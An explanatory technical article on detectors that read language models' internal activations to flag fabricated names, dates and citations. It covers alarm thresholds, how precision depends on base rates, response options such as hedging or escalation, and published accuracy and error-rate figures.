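# What to do when an internal detector flags a possible fabrication: thresholds, base rates and escalation

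## What is an internal alarm, and what can a system do when it fires?

Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants, sometimes make up names, dates or court cases. An internal alarm is a much smaller program that reads the numbers the model computes while it writes, and flags a statement when those numbers resemble the ones that went with made-up statements in the past.

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) shows a long passage of model-written legal text in which a detector has highlighted the words it scored as likely fabrications. One highlighted phrase, "at his residence in San Diego", reads like any other detail in a case summary, but the model had made it up. If the highlighted words were instead a case citation in a memo that a lawyer planned to file that afternoon, the system would have to decide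 how to respond to the flag, even though the detector is sometimes wrong.

### From activations to a score

Here, a fabrication is a specific statement by a model, such as a name, date or citation, that is false or unsupported. "Hallucination" is a more common and broader term, since people also use it for faulty reasoning. Some errors don't fit the narrower term well. For example, if a memo cites a real case for something the court never held, every name is genuine and there is no single invented item to mark. Obeso and colleagues list such errors among the limits of their method.

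A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. To produce the next token it passes the text so far through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a long list of numbers for each token. These lists are the model's activations, or hidden states. The user never sees them, but whoever runs the model can read them. A classifier that does so is a white-box detector. The commonest kind is a probe, a small classifier trained on activations, and the simplest probe is linear:

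p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is the activation at one token in one chosen layer, and w is a list with one weight for each number in h. The product w·h multiplies each number in h by its weight and adds up the results, and b is a constant. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts any number z to a score between 0 and 1. A z of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a z of 2 gives 0.88, and a z of −2 gives 0.12.

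Training the probe means finding w and b. Obeso and colleagues had models write thousands of answers full of names and dates, and had a second model with web search look those items up. They then fitted the probe so that p was high on unsupported items and low elsewhere. Once trained, the probe takes very little compute to run. Alkiek, Lee and colleagues (2026) found no measurable added delay from the probe in *HARISSA*, their system for small models that run on local hardware.

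### From a score to an alarm

An alarm fires when a score crosses a threshold that someone set beforehand. The score can be for a token, a named item or the whole response, and which of these is used matters more than one might expect.

An error often sits in a single token. In "born in 2002", for example, perhaps only the last digits are wrong. Obeso and colleagues therefore give an item the highest score of any token in it. For a whole response, one can take the highest score again or combine the scores. *TruthLens* (2025), a design proposal from vLLM Semantic Router, combines them by multiplying together the chances that each part is sound and subtracting the product from 1. Ten parts that each score 0.1 then give a response score of 0.65, compared with 0.1 under the highest-score rule. With a threshold of 0.5, only the combined score would trigger an alarm.

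Long answers make whole-response alarms hard to use. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) prompted a model for detailed answers and counted about 65 checkable items in each, of which about 42 had support. If a detector wrongly flagged one supported item in ten, and its mistakes were independent, those 42 items alone would set off a whole-response alarm 99% of the time. Prasad and colleagues, like Obeso and colleagues, flag individual items.

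### Counting right and wrong alarms

Each statement is either fabricated or sound, and the detector either flags it or lets it pass, so there are four possible outcomes. The table gives hypothetical counts for 1,000 statements, 100 of them fabricated. Its detector performs about as well as Obeso and colleagues' best probes did on long answers.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
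| Fabricated | 70 correct flags | 30 misses | 100 |
| Sound | 90 false flags | 810 correct passes | 900 |
| Total | 160 | 840 | 1,000 |

The false positive rate is the share of sound statements that the detector flags, here 90 of 900, or 10%. Recall is the share of fabrications that it flags, here 70 of 100, or 70%. Together, these two figures are the detector's operating point, and moving the threshold changes both. Precision is the share of flagged statements that are fabricated, here 70 of 160, or 44%.

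More than half the flags in the table are wrong, even though the false positive rate is 10%, because sound statements outnumber fabricated ones nine to one. The false positive rate is the share of sound statements that are flagged, not the share of flags that are wrong. Precision depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all statements that are fabricated (10% here).

Two further measures describe the scores without depending on a single threshold. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen fabrication scores higher than a randomly chosen sound statement, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It is useful for comparing detectors, but it averages over thresholds that nobody would use. In *Actionable Hallucination Detection*, Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026) looked for invented details in the commands that models send to other software. A linear probe had a seemingly respectable AUC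 of 0.78 but caught only 3.8% of the invented details at a false positive rate of 1%.

A detector is calibrated if its scores match the actual frequencies, so that about 30% of the statements that score 0.3 turn out to be fabricated. A calibrated detector can still be useless. One that gave every statement in the table a score of 0.1 would be perfectly calibrated but have an AUC of 0.5. A detector can also rank statements well and be poorly calibrated, since halving every score ruins the calibration without changing the ranking. Engineers can often fix poor calibration afterwards. Alkiek and colleagues, for example, adjust their probe's raw scores against a separate set of graded answers so that they can treat the result as a probability.

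### The menu of responses

In the example of the lawyer's memo with one flagged citation, the system has roughly six options, and each has a downside whether the alarm is right or wrong.

| Response | Cost if the citation is invented | Cost if the citation is real |
|---|---|---|
| Pass: deliver the memo unchanged | The lawyer may file an invented case | None |
| Hedge: deliver it with a mark of doubt | The lawyer must do the checking, and may skip it | A needless check, and perhaps less attention to the next mark |
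| Abstain: withhold the answer and say that the system does not know | The sound parts of the memo are lost too | The lawyer loses a correct answer |
| Retrieve: look for evidence before delivering | Delay and search fees, and the search may mislead | The same delay and fees, and a failed search may cast doubt on a real case |
| Rewrite: have the model correct or withdraw the citation | The replacement may be invented as well | A true statement becomes vague or false |
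| Escalate: pass the case to a stronger model or a person | Fees or working time, and the second judge may also err | The same expense with nothing to show for it |

Retrieving and escalating take about the same effort whether the alarm is right or false, so they are good options when the detector is unreliable and the checks take little effort. But if the system abstains or rewrites after a false alarm, it discards something that was correct.

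When an item's score reaches 0.7, the rewriting system of Prasad and colleagues prompts the model, in a separate exchange, to maintain, correct or retract the statement. The "maintain" option lets the model overrule a false alarm. If the model changes a sound statement anyway, the evaluation records the outcome as "unstable".

To compare wrong answers, delays and referrals to a person, a designer needs a common unit. Alkiek and colleagues use one wrong answer delivered to the user. They express a second of waiting and a referral as fractions or multiples of that unit, and choose their thresholds to keep the average total low.

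### HaluGate, a menu in working software

vLLM is open-source software for running language models. Its Semantic Router sits between an application and a set of models and picks a model for each request. One component of the router, HaluGate, checks the answers on their way back. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *vLLM Semantic Router*, describe three stages. A first classifier decides whether the question calls for facts at all, and lets 40–60% of requests skip the rest. A second marks the stretches of the answer that the supplied documents or database results do not support. A third sorts those stretches into ones that contradict the material and ones that merely go beyond it.

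HaluGate is not a white-box detector. It compares texts and never touches activations, so it has nothing to work with when a model answers from memory. It is useful here for its settings. The operator chooses one of four actions for when the detector, by default at a threshold of 0.8, finds something:

- `none` writes the finding to a log and changes nothing else.
- `header` delivers the answer unchanged and attaches the finding as metadata, which other software can read and the user normally does not see.
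- `body` puts a warning into the text of the answer.
- `block` withholds the answer and returns an error.

vLLM (2025) illustrates the second of these with a question about the Eiffel Tower. A lookup had correctly returned 1887–1889 and 330 metres, and the model wrote 1950 and 500 metres. The metadata would list both wrong figures along with a severity grade. The application could then show a disclaimer, put the answer in a queue for human review, or block it.

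In terms of the menu above, `none` is a pass, `body` is a hedge, and `block` is a blunt kind of abstention, since an error message doesn't tell the user that the system is unsure. `header` leaves the choice to the application. These four options don't include retrieving, rewriting or escalating, although an application can build them on top of `header`. The TruthLens proposal would add two of them to the router, a rewrite by the same model and a cross-check by several models.

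There is a separate setting for factual questions that arrive with nothing to check the answer against. vLLM Semantic Router's *Hallucination Detection*, a page of the documentation, lists only `header`, `body` and `none` for it. That seems sensible, as blocking would mean refusing every factual question that comes without documents. (The names of the settings are not stable. The example in vLLM Semantic Router's *Hallucination*, another documentation page, has "annotate" and "warn" in the same places.)

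### Before, during or after writing

Which responses remain open depends a good deal on when the alarm fires.

The earliest an alarm can fire is after the model has read the question and before it has written anything. There is no statement to judge yet, so *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026) defines the target as the chance of a wrong answer over all the answers the model might give. If the model would get a question wrong in 30% of attempts, the ideal score is 0.3, and the one answer it goes on to write may well be correct. An alarm this early lets the system search first, send the question to a stronger model or decline, without wasting work on a discarded answer. The system cannot yet mark or rewrite a doubtful phrase.

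Early alarms are also weaker. Alkiek and colleagues put one probe at the end of the question and another at the end of the answer. On MedQA, a set of clinical exam questions, the early probe had an AUC of 0.63 and the late one 0.83. The gap was smaller on a set of general reasoning problems, at 0.81 against 0.92. They attribute this to the difficulty of a reasoning problem being partly visible in its wording, whereas the difficulty of a medical question depends entirely on whether the model knows the fact.

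Whether a weak early signal is worth using depends on what it saves. With a single model on one device, the tuning procedure set the early threshold to zero, effectively ignoring the early probe. On a server with models of four sizes, the early probe let the system skip small models that were likely to fail. Without the probe, accuracy on MedQA fell by 6.3 points at similar speed.

While a model is writing, the signal tends to arrive with the error. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh's signal, which they describe as "reactive, not prescient", jumps above 95% as the model writes the unsupported detail. *Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* (2026) reports a score that crosses 0.70 within about 1.2 tokens of the start of a factual error. A system that shows each word as it is generated will already have shown the beginning of the error by then, unless it holds the text back by a few words.

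An alarm at this stage lets the system do two things it could not do earlier. It can stop mid-sentence and abstain, as Obeso and colleagues' system did whenever any token crossed the threshold. Or it can insert a correction immediately and let the model continue from there. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a plain-language account of Prasad and colleagues' system, explains that correcting early keeps later statements from building on the first mistake.

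Once the answer is complete, the system can choose any of the available responses, and the detector has the most information to work with. But discarding the answer wastes the time spent generating it. Alkiek and colleagues found that a small model took about 10 seconds to answer a MedQA question directly and 81 seconds when it reasoned first. If the user has been reading the answer as it was generated, the system also has to retract it.

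Commands to other software are an exception, because a finished command does nothing until the system executes it. Suppose a user asks for a flight to Sydney without giving a date, and the model fills one in. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh's detector reads the finished booking command and outputs "ungrounded: date". The system then holds back the command and returns that message to the model, which can ask the user when they want to fly.

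## How accurate are detectors that read a model's internal states?

On long answers full of names and dates, the best probes catch about 70% of fabrications if the operator accepts false flags on 10% of genuine items. Other published scores range from almost perfect to no better than guessing, and much of that spread seems to come from how researchers built their tests.

### Invented details in long answers

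The fullest results on long answers come from Obeso and colleagues. They studied five open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect, and drew on more than 20,000 prompts about subjects such as medicine, law and the lives of notable people. Each prompt ended by asking for as many specific details as possible, which encourages a model to make things up.

Claude Sonnet 4 picked out the named items, looked them up and labelled each one "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient information". The researchers treated the last two labels as fabrications, so some real but obscure items were probably counted as fabricated. An item also had to fit its sentence, so a real date attached to the wrong event counted as an error.

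The researchers trained two kinds of probe on these labels. The linear probe uses the formula given earlier and doesn't change the model. The LoRA (low-rank adaptation) probe also adds small trainable matrices to the model's layers, so that the activations give the linear part a clearer signal.

Some uncertainty measures that need no labels serve as a comparison. Token entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. Semantic entropy is high when the model continues the text ten times from just before the item and the continuations have many different meanings. The table gives results for Llama-3.3-70B, the largest of the five models. Each cell shows the AUC, then the recall at a 10% false positive rate.

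| Test set | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long factual answers) | 0.71 / 30% | 0.71 / 39% | 0.87 / 65% | 0.90 / 72% |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.65 / 24% | 0.60 / 26% | 0.87 / 65% | 0.91 / 71% |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.84 / 55% | 0.81 / 55% | 0.95 / 86% | 0.98 / 95% |
| MATH (worked problems) | 0.69 / 32% | 0.79 / 40% | 0.86 / 69% | 0.88 / 65% |

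The probes did well on HealthBench and MATH, although their training data included nothing from either. The TriviaQA figures overstate the probes' accuracy, because the researchers kept only questions that the model got right all five times or wrong all five times. On LongFact, linear probes had a recall of 54–59% and LoRA probes 62–68% for the four smaller models, which have 7 to 24 billion parameters.

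The LoRA probe alters the model it monitors. With the default settings on Llama-3.1-8B, an AI judge preferred the altered model's answers to the original's only 34% of the time. A stronger penalty for drifting from the original model's output raised this to 53%, while the AUC fell only from 0.894 to 0.890. So it seems possible to get nearly all of the extra accuracy without making the answers worse.

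Probes trained only on short answers to trivia questions don't work very well on long answers. They scored about 0.10 AUC lower than probes trained on long answers, however many short answers the researchers added. Trivia questions are convenient for training because their correct answers are already known, while labelling long answers is expensive.

### Why AUC is the wrong number for an operator

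Two detectors with the same AUC can differ a lot at the false positive rate an operator would choose, because AUC averages over all thresholds, including ones nobody would use. On LongFact, token entropy and semantic entropy both have an AUC of 0.71, but at a 10% false positive rate, semantic entropy catches 39% of the fabrications and token entropy catches 30%.

AUC can even point to the wrong detector. On MATH the LoRA probe has the higher AUC, while the linear probe catches more of the wrong solutions, 69% against 65%. (There were only 500 problems, so that particular gap could be chance.)

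A 10% false positive rate is also fairly high for answers with dozens of checkable items. Obeso and colleagues report recall only at this rate, and recall at 1% or 2% would be lower. They consider the probes too unreliable for production use, partly because they lost about half of the correct answers when they tried stopping the answer whenever the probe fired.

### Errors in the labels

All of these figures treat Claude's labels as the truth, so they depend on how accurate those labels are. Obeso and colleagues checked the labels in two main ways. A person independently looked up 50 of the items and agreed with Claude on 84% of them. The researchers also had a model reword Wikipedia passages and plant 904 known errors in them. Claude caught 729 of these, a recall of 80.6%, and wrongly marked 15.8% of the unchanged items as fabricated.

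Claude correctly labelled every altered item that it picked out to check, but it failed to pick some out. Training treats an overlooked fabrication as background text, which trains the probe to give it a low score. The researchers reduced this effect by giving labelled items ten times the weight of background text. Real items that Claude marked as fabricated train the probe to flag true statements, probably the ones that are hard to confirm by web search.

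The same errors distort the measurements. The evaluation scores only the items Claude picked out, so the 72% recall is a share of the fabrications Claude found. Suppose Claude also overlooks about one fabrication in five (19.4%) in real answers. The probe's recall over all fabrications would then be 58% (0.806 × 72%) if it caught none of the overlooked ones, and still 72% if it caught them as often as the others.

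Wrongly labeling sound items as fabricated makes probes look worse than they are. Suppose Claude picks out 1,000 items, of which 300 are fabricated. It labels those 300 correctly but also labels 15.8% of the 700 sound items, or 111, as fabricated. A perfect detector would flag only the 300, so its measured recall would be 300 out of 411, or 73%. Some of the probes' apparent misses are therefore probably true statements.

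On the other hand, a probe trained on Claude's labels may also have learned to repeat Claude's mistakes, which the evaluation would then count as correct. It's hard to know which of these effects is larger. Relabelling 224 answers with Claude Opus 4, a stronger model, raised the AUC by about 0.01. This is somewhat reassuring, but two models from one developer may well make the same mistakes.

### Near-perfect scores

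Some studies report much higher accuracy. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, trained linear probes on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The probes had an AUC of 0.997 to 0.998 on HaluEval-QA, a widely used benchmark.

Each HaluEval-QA item contains a background passage, a question, a correct answer and a made-up one. The model under test reads one of the answers instead of writing its own, and the probe classifies the model's activations. A probe could do well by learning how the made-up answers tend to be worded, which wouldn't help it detect a model's own fabrications.

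Another of Aiersilan's results hints that this may be happening. A simple measure of how widely the model's attention spreads in its first block, where the model has done little more than take in the words, had an AUC of 0.87 to 0.94 on HaluEval-QA. No such measure exceeded 0.78 on the other three benchmarks. Aiersilan attributes this to attention concentrating when the background passage supports the answer. That could be right, but the measure would then reflect how the answer compares with the passage more than what the model knows.

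In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) tried to measure how much of the reported progress in detection comes from the way benchmarks are built. They ran 22 detectors on six benchmarks and tested the leading ones on 12 models. Their control, a score that compares the wording of the made-up and correct answers without using a model, had an AUC of 0.98 on HaluEval. Their own probe, DRIFT, which reads how activations change between layers, had an AUC of 0.96 on the benchmark's ready-made answers, but only 0.62 when the model wrote its own.

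In their version of HaluEval, the prompt contains both the correct answer and the made-up one. Aiersilan showed the model one answer at a time, so the near-perfect scores might not fall as far. But until someone repeats that experiment with answers the model wrote itself, 0.998 isn't a usable estimate of how well a probe would perform in deployment.

A probe's accuracy depends on the set-up, even when the benchmark and the model are the same. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Aiersilan's linear probe had an AUC of 0.91 when Llama-3.1-8B read the benchmark's ready-made answers. Hussain and Kantarcioglu got 0.66 with the same model and benchmark, using SAPLMA, the 2023 probe design that Aiersilan also followed.

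Probes did better on HaluBench, where models answer freely. SAPLMA and DRIFT both scored 0.91 with Llama-3.3-70B and averaged 0.88 over the 12 models. Most detectors that learn without labels did far worse. The text-only control reached 0.77, so wording probably explains part of the probes' success here too, but not all of it.

On RAGTruth, by contrast, SAPLMA and DRIFT scored 0.46 and 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. In this benchmark, models answer from supplied documents and human annotators mark whatever the documents don't support. Hussain and Kantarcioglu say that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57, but their results table lists one at 0.78 and another at 0.39.

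A model's activations can help detect fabrications in answers based on supplied documents. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.88 to 0.89 on RAGTruth with a simple linear probe. The probe reads the activations of an "observer", a separate model that reads the documents, the question and the finished answer but writes nothing.

The most likely reason for the gap is the amount of training data. Rathmayr and colleagues had 15,090 labelled answers, whereas PARALLAX used at most 500 per benchmark for DRIFT and held back a fifth of them for testing. DRIFT takes in 49,164 numbers per answer, so with only about 400 training examples it could easily memorise them and learn nothing general. Rathmayr and colleagues had this problem even with their larger set. With default settings, their probe on the full activations fitted its training answers almost perfectly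 but scored only 0.79 to 0.85 on new ones. Limiting how closely the probe could fit the training answers removed most of that difference. Nobody has yet run one team's probe on the other's training set, so this explanation is still a guess.

### Accuracy on different kinds of task

A fairer comparison tests every detector on the same answers, generated by the model itself. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors this way on 17 datasets, using four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini labelled each whole answer as correct or not, using reference answers. The table shows AUCs for Llama-3.1-8B. Perplexity measures how improbable the answer's words were under the model, and stated confidence is the model's output when prompted to rate how likely its answer is to be correct.

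| Task | SAPLMA probe | Perplexity | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands to other software | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| Mathematics | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Question answering | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Answers from supplied documents | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Computer code | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Science problems | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Multilingual questions | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Summaries | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.56 |

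The same probe design is very good at spotting faulty software commands but rather poor on summaries, even though a separate probe was trained for each dataset. An operator therefore can't assume that a score from one task will hold for another. Probes often do even worse on a new kind of input if they aren't retrained.

Access to activations doesn't guarantee a good detector either. Averaged over all tasks, methods that read activations scored about the same as methods that use only output probabilities (0.650 against 0.646 on Qwen3-8B, and 0.659 against 0.665 on Llama-3.2-3B). The activation methods varied widely, though. On Llama-3.2-3B, the best of them, MIND, scored 0.75 overall, while CCS, which looks for a "truth direction" without using labels, scored 0.57.

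### Do probes beat plain output confidence?

Output probabilities are much easier to use than activations, because the model computes them anyway and perplexity needs no labelled data. There would be little reason to build a probe if output probabilities worked as well.

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, argue that a confidence score computed from the probabilities of the answer's tokens works better than a probe of the model's internal states. They compared the two on seven models' answers to 500 TriviaQA questions. The confidence score did better in all five models with at least 410 million parameters. The largest gap was on Pythia-6.9B, reported as 0.157 AUC in the abstract but 0.101 in the results table, where the probe scores 0.660 and the confidence score 0.761.

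These models are small by current standards, with at most 7 billion parameters, and only one of the seven was trained to follow instructions. The comparison also puts the probe at a disadvantage. It was trained on at most 500 labelled answers and read only one position, either just before the answer or within its first few tokens, whereas the confidence score covered the whole answer.

Still, Obeso and colleagues saw a similar result in a different set-up, using Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA. At a 10% false positive rate, token entropy caught 86% of wrong answers, the linear probe 76% and the LoRA probe 91%. With the 70-billion-parameter model, the linear probe did better than token entropy, catching 86% against 55%.

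On long answers, the probes did clearly better with both models. A plausible reason is that a model writing at length is often unsure how to phrase something it knows, so a low probability is a weaker sign that the content is false. Li and colleagues' results also mostly favour probes, with SAPLMA beating perplexity in 27 of the 32 combinations of task and model in their main table.

For short factual answers from a small model, output confidence may detect fabrications better than a probe while using fewer resources. For long answers or larger models, the evidence favours a probe trained on plenty of labelled data. Asking the model is a poor substitute for the probe in those cases. When Obeso and colleagues asked models whether particular sentences in their own long answers contained a hallucination, the AUC was only 0.58 to 0.68.

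### Which fabrications get through

Obeso and colleagues found roughly similar accuracy for dates, people, organisations and other types of item. Accuracy is more likely to drop for certain kinds of error, two of which matter a good deal for what a system should do when the detector flags nothing.

One is a false relation between real things, like the miscited court case mentioned earlier. The labels cover some of these, because Claude sometimes marked a longer phrase, such as "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946", when it couldn't pin an error on a single name or number. But half of the labelled items were no longer than five tokens, and the study gives no separate recall for false relations. The probes did catch about two thirds of the wrong MATH solutions, which usually contain no invented names, but this is at best indirect evidence that they would catch a false relation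 in a lawyer's memo.

The other kind is an error that the model makes consistently. Darshan, A and colleagues (2026), in *The Detectability Gap*, asked four models each question three times. When asked which sport Masahito Noto plays, one model answered "baseball" every time, but the correct answer is football. The paper calls this kind of error a "Ghost". When asked who composed *The Mission*, the same model gave different wrong answers, which the paper calls "Flickering".

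Detectors that look for disagreement between repeated answers do well on Flickering errors, with AUCs of 0.80 to 0.96, but no better than guessing on Ghosts, with AUCs of 0.34 to 0.55. Darshan and colleagues point out that this is partly circular, because they used agreement between answers both to sort the errors and to detect them. So they kept the same two groups and tried other measures, such as how much the wording of the full responses varied. Ghosts were still harder to detect in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, by 0.08 to 0.29 AUC.

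Ghosts made up between 16% and 77% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and dataset. The model's own confidence may not help either. On TriviaQA, one of the four models, LLaDA, had an average confidence of 0.95 both when it was right and when it was wrong.

The paper doesn't test activation probes, so it leaves open whether they share this weakness. In PARALLAX, a detector that measures how much activations vary between repeated answers had an AUC of 0.27 on TruthfulQA, whose questions target common misconceptions. It usually rated false answers as more reliable than true ones, which Hussain and Kantarcioglu attribute to models repeating popular myths with little variation. SAPLMA, a probe trained on labelled errors, scored 0.75 with the same model. Such a probe can apparently catch some confident mistakes that repeated sampling misses, although 0.75 is well below SAPLMA's 0.91 on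 HaluBench.

### Larger and newer models

None of these studies tests a frontier model from 2026. *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation* (Han, Band and colleagues, 2025) covers the largest models, which are open-weight and have up to 405 billion parameters. On long answers, its probes performed about as well as methods that sample many answers, with up to 100 times less computation.

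Only the developer of a closed model can read its activations, but an outsider can use an observer, which needs only the text. How well this works may depend on the observer's knowledge. Obeso and colleagues tested each of their five probes on the other models' answers, and all five did worse on text from larger models. They suggest that a larger model states true things that a smaller one can't recognise as true.

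An observer's knowledge should matter less when it is given the source documents, and in Rathmayr and colleagues' tests, an observer with 3 billion parameters did nearly as well as one with 14 billion. But results also varied with the model that wrote the answers. The larger observer had an AUC of 0.92 on answers from Llama-2-13B, 46% of which contained unsupported material, and 0.81 on answers from GPT-4, 9% of which did.

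## When an alarm fires, how likely is it to be right?

The chance that an alarm is right depends mostly on how often the model fabricates. Alarms from a detector as accurate as the best current probes would be right about 64% of the time on a model that fabricates 20% of its statements, but only about 7% of the time on a model that fabricates 1%. Measured error rates for real models range from below 1% to above 20%.

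### Precision at three base rates

The LoRA probe that Obeso and colleagues trained for Llama-3.3-70B has a recall of 72% at a 10% false positive rate. If it scores 10,000 statements and 5% of them are fabricated, it flags 360 of the 500 fabrications and 950 of the 9,500 sound statements. Only 360 of the 1,310 flags, or 27%, are right.

| Base rate | Fabrications flagged | Sound statements flagged | Precision | Fabricated share of unflagged statements |
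|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,440 of 2,000 | 800 of 8,000 | 64% | 7.2% |
| 5% | 360 of 500 | 950 of 9,500 | 27% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 72 of 100 | 990 of 9,900 | 7% | 0.3% |

Bayes' rule gives the same results without the counting. With r for recall, f for the false positive rate and b for the base rate:

precision = r·b / (r·b + f·(1 − b))

The numerator is the share of all statements that are both fabricated and flagged. The denominator is that share plus the share of all statements that are sound but flagged. For a base rate of 5%, the fraction is 0.036 / (0.036 + 0.095), or 0.27.

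It's often easier to work with odds:

odds that a flagged statement is fabricated = (b / (1 − b)) × (r / f)

For this probe, r/f is 7.2, so an alarm multiplies the odds of fabrication by 7.2 at any base rate. At a base rate of 20%, the odds go from 1:4 to 7.2:4, a 64% chance that the alarm is right. At 1%, they go from 1:99 to 7.2:99, a 7% chance. Precision reaches 50% at a base rate of about 12%, and below that most alarms are false.

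The formula also shows that reducing false positives raises precision more than catching more fabrications. At a base rate of 1%, perfect recall would raise precision only from 7% to 9%. Halving the false positive rate to 5%, with recall still at 72%, would raise it to 13%.

### Why a more reliable model has less reliable alarms

When the base rate falls from 20% to 1%, the same detector's correct flags drop from 1,440 to 72 and its false flags rise from 800 to 990. Users are much better off, because the model now makes up 100 statements instead of 2,000. But the share of flags that are correct falls from 64% to 7%, so the detector seems broken to anyone who sees only the alarms.

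To keep precision at 64% with the same recall, the false positive rate would have to fall from 10% to 0.4%.

Base rates sometimes fall sharply. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model behind ChatGPT, had roughly 60% lower factual error rates than GPT-5.5 Instant on three sets of difficult prompts. If a base rate of 5% fell by the same proportion, to 2%, an unchanged detector's precision would drop from 27% to 13%.

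In practice the detector may well get worse too, as Rathmayr and colleagues' observer did on answers from GPT-4. A better model has presumably stopped making the easy mistakes, and its remaining mistakes could be harder to detect.

### How false alarms add up in a long answer

Suppose an answer contains 60 sound items and the detector wrongly flags each with a probability of 10%. The expected number of false flags is six. If the detector's mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one is

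1 − (1 − f)^n = 1 − 0.9^60 = 99.8%

So nearly every answer would carry a false flag, including answers with no errors at all.

To hold the chance of any false flag among 60 sound items to 5%, the false-positive rate per item, f, must satisfy (1 − f)^60 = 0.95. So f is about 0.085%, or one sound item in 1,170, which is less than a hundredth of the 10% rate at which Obeso and colleagues report recall.

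At a false positive rate of 0.085%, the probe would catch roughly 10% of fabrications, assuming that the scores of fabricated and sound items follow two bell curves of equal width. Curves fitted to the known operating point imply an AUC of 0.91, close to the measured 0.90, which gives the assumption some support.

The true figure could be even lower. The same assumption gives a recall of 11% at a 1% false positive rate for Vijayvargiya and Lokesh's probe, but they measured 3.8%.

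The detector's mistakes probably aren't independent, though. If an answer is about an obscure subject, for example, the probe might give high scores to many true statements in it. The average is still six false flags per answer, but they are concentrated in fewer answers.

Suppose the false positive rate is 1% in the easier four fifths of answers and 46% in the difficult fifth, for an average of 10%. Then about 56% of answers have at least one false flag, compared with 99.8% if every item had an independent 10% chance of a false flag. Most of the easier answers have none, while the difficult ones average about 28 each. In the extreme case, where the detector flags either every item in an answer or none, only 10% of answers have false flags.

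Correlation therefore makes the 5% target easier to meet, but an operator can't count on it without measuring it. A rate of 5%/60, or 0.083%, meets the target however the mistakes are related, because the chance of at least one false flag can't exceed the sum of the separate chances. The rate for independent mistakes is almost the same, so assuming independence is close to planning for the worst case.

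Clustering also affects how much evidence each flag provides. If one answer has 28 flags, they may all have the same cause, so it would be a mistake to count them as 28 separate pieces of evidence that the answer is bad.

### How often current models are wrong

Published error rates for recent models range from under 1% to 86%. Much of this spread comes from differences in what the researchers counted and how they picked the questions.

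OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* provides the figures closest to ordinary use, comparing four models that could search the web. For GPT-4o, 12.9% of claims were incorrect, and 20.6% of responses had at least one major incorrect claim. For the reasoning version of GPT-5, the rates were 4.5% and 4.8%. The four models averaged about six to eight correct claims per response.

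OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a similar test of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. A grading model with web access checked the responses for factual errors. The card presents the results in charts, and Aigazine gives the figures as 0.8% of claims wrong and 5.8% of responses with at least one major error. In five subject areas, including law and finance, the hallucination rate with browsing was below 1%.

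OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reports that 6.1% of the model's answers contained errors with search and 12.0% without it. An operator whose system doesn't search should therefore expect a higher base rate than the figure with search.

Confusing the rate per claim with the rate per response can make a detector look far better than it is. With the 5.8% response rate as the base rate and the probe's 10% false positive rate, the formula gives a precision of 31%. But the 10% is a rate per item. If errors are independent, a response with seven sound items would get at least one false flag 52% of the time. For a detector that flags individual items, the base rate should be the rate per claim, which is 0.8% and gives a precision of 5%.

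Even rates per claim are hard to compare across studies. According to Aigazine, the GPT-5.2 charts also show that GPT-5's reasoning version got 1.1% of claims wrong and made a major error in 7.3% of responses. In the earlier test, the figures were 4.5% and 4.8%. The rate per claim in the later test was therefore about a quarter of the earlier rate, while the rate per response was about 50% higher. The prompts or the model version may have changed, or the grader may have divided answers into many more claims.

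The grader's mistakes matter more as the true error rate falls. OpenAI notes that the models it uses to detect errors may be wrong themselves. If the grader marked 0.5% of correct claims as errors, those mistakes would make up more than half of a measured error rate of 0.8%.

Obeso and colleagues' labelling system has a false positive rate of 15.8%, so it would mark about 16% of items as fabricated even if the model fabricated only 1%. OpenAI's grader marked only 0.8% of all claims, so its false positive rate must be far lower, but it could be missing real errors. The true error rate could therefore be higher or lower than the published one.

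OpenAI's hallucination tests for its newer models use harder prompts. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on conversations that users had flagged as containing factual errors, and OpenAI warns that error rates on them should be much higher than in production. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, which helps compare the two models but doesn't give a base rate for ordinary use. The rate for the strongest models of late 2026 is probably below GPT-5.2's, but this is a guess based on the trend.

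Error rates are much higher on benchmarks designed to be difficult. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) picked random subjects from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and prompted 25 models for a short overview of each that included three specific facts. GPT-5 got 23.9% of the checked facts wrong, the lowest rate of any model. Among the larger commercial models, about 40% of responses had one wrong fact and another 19% had two or three. The scoring counts omitted facts as wrong, so not all of these errors are fabrications.

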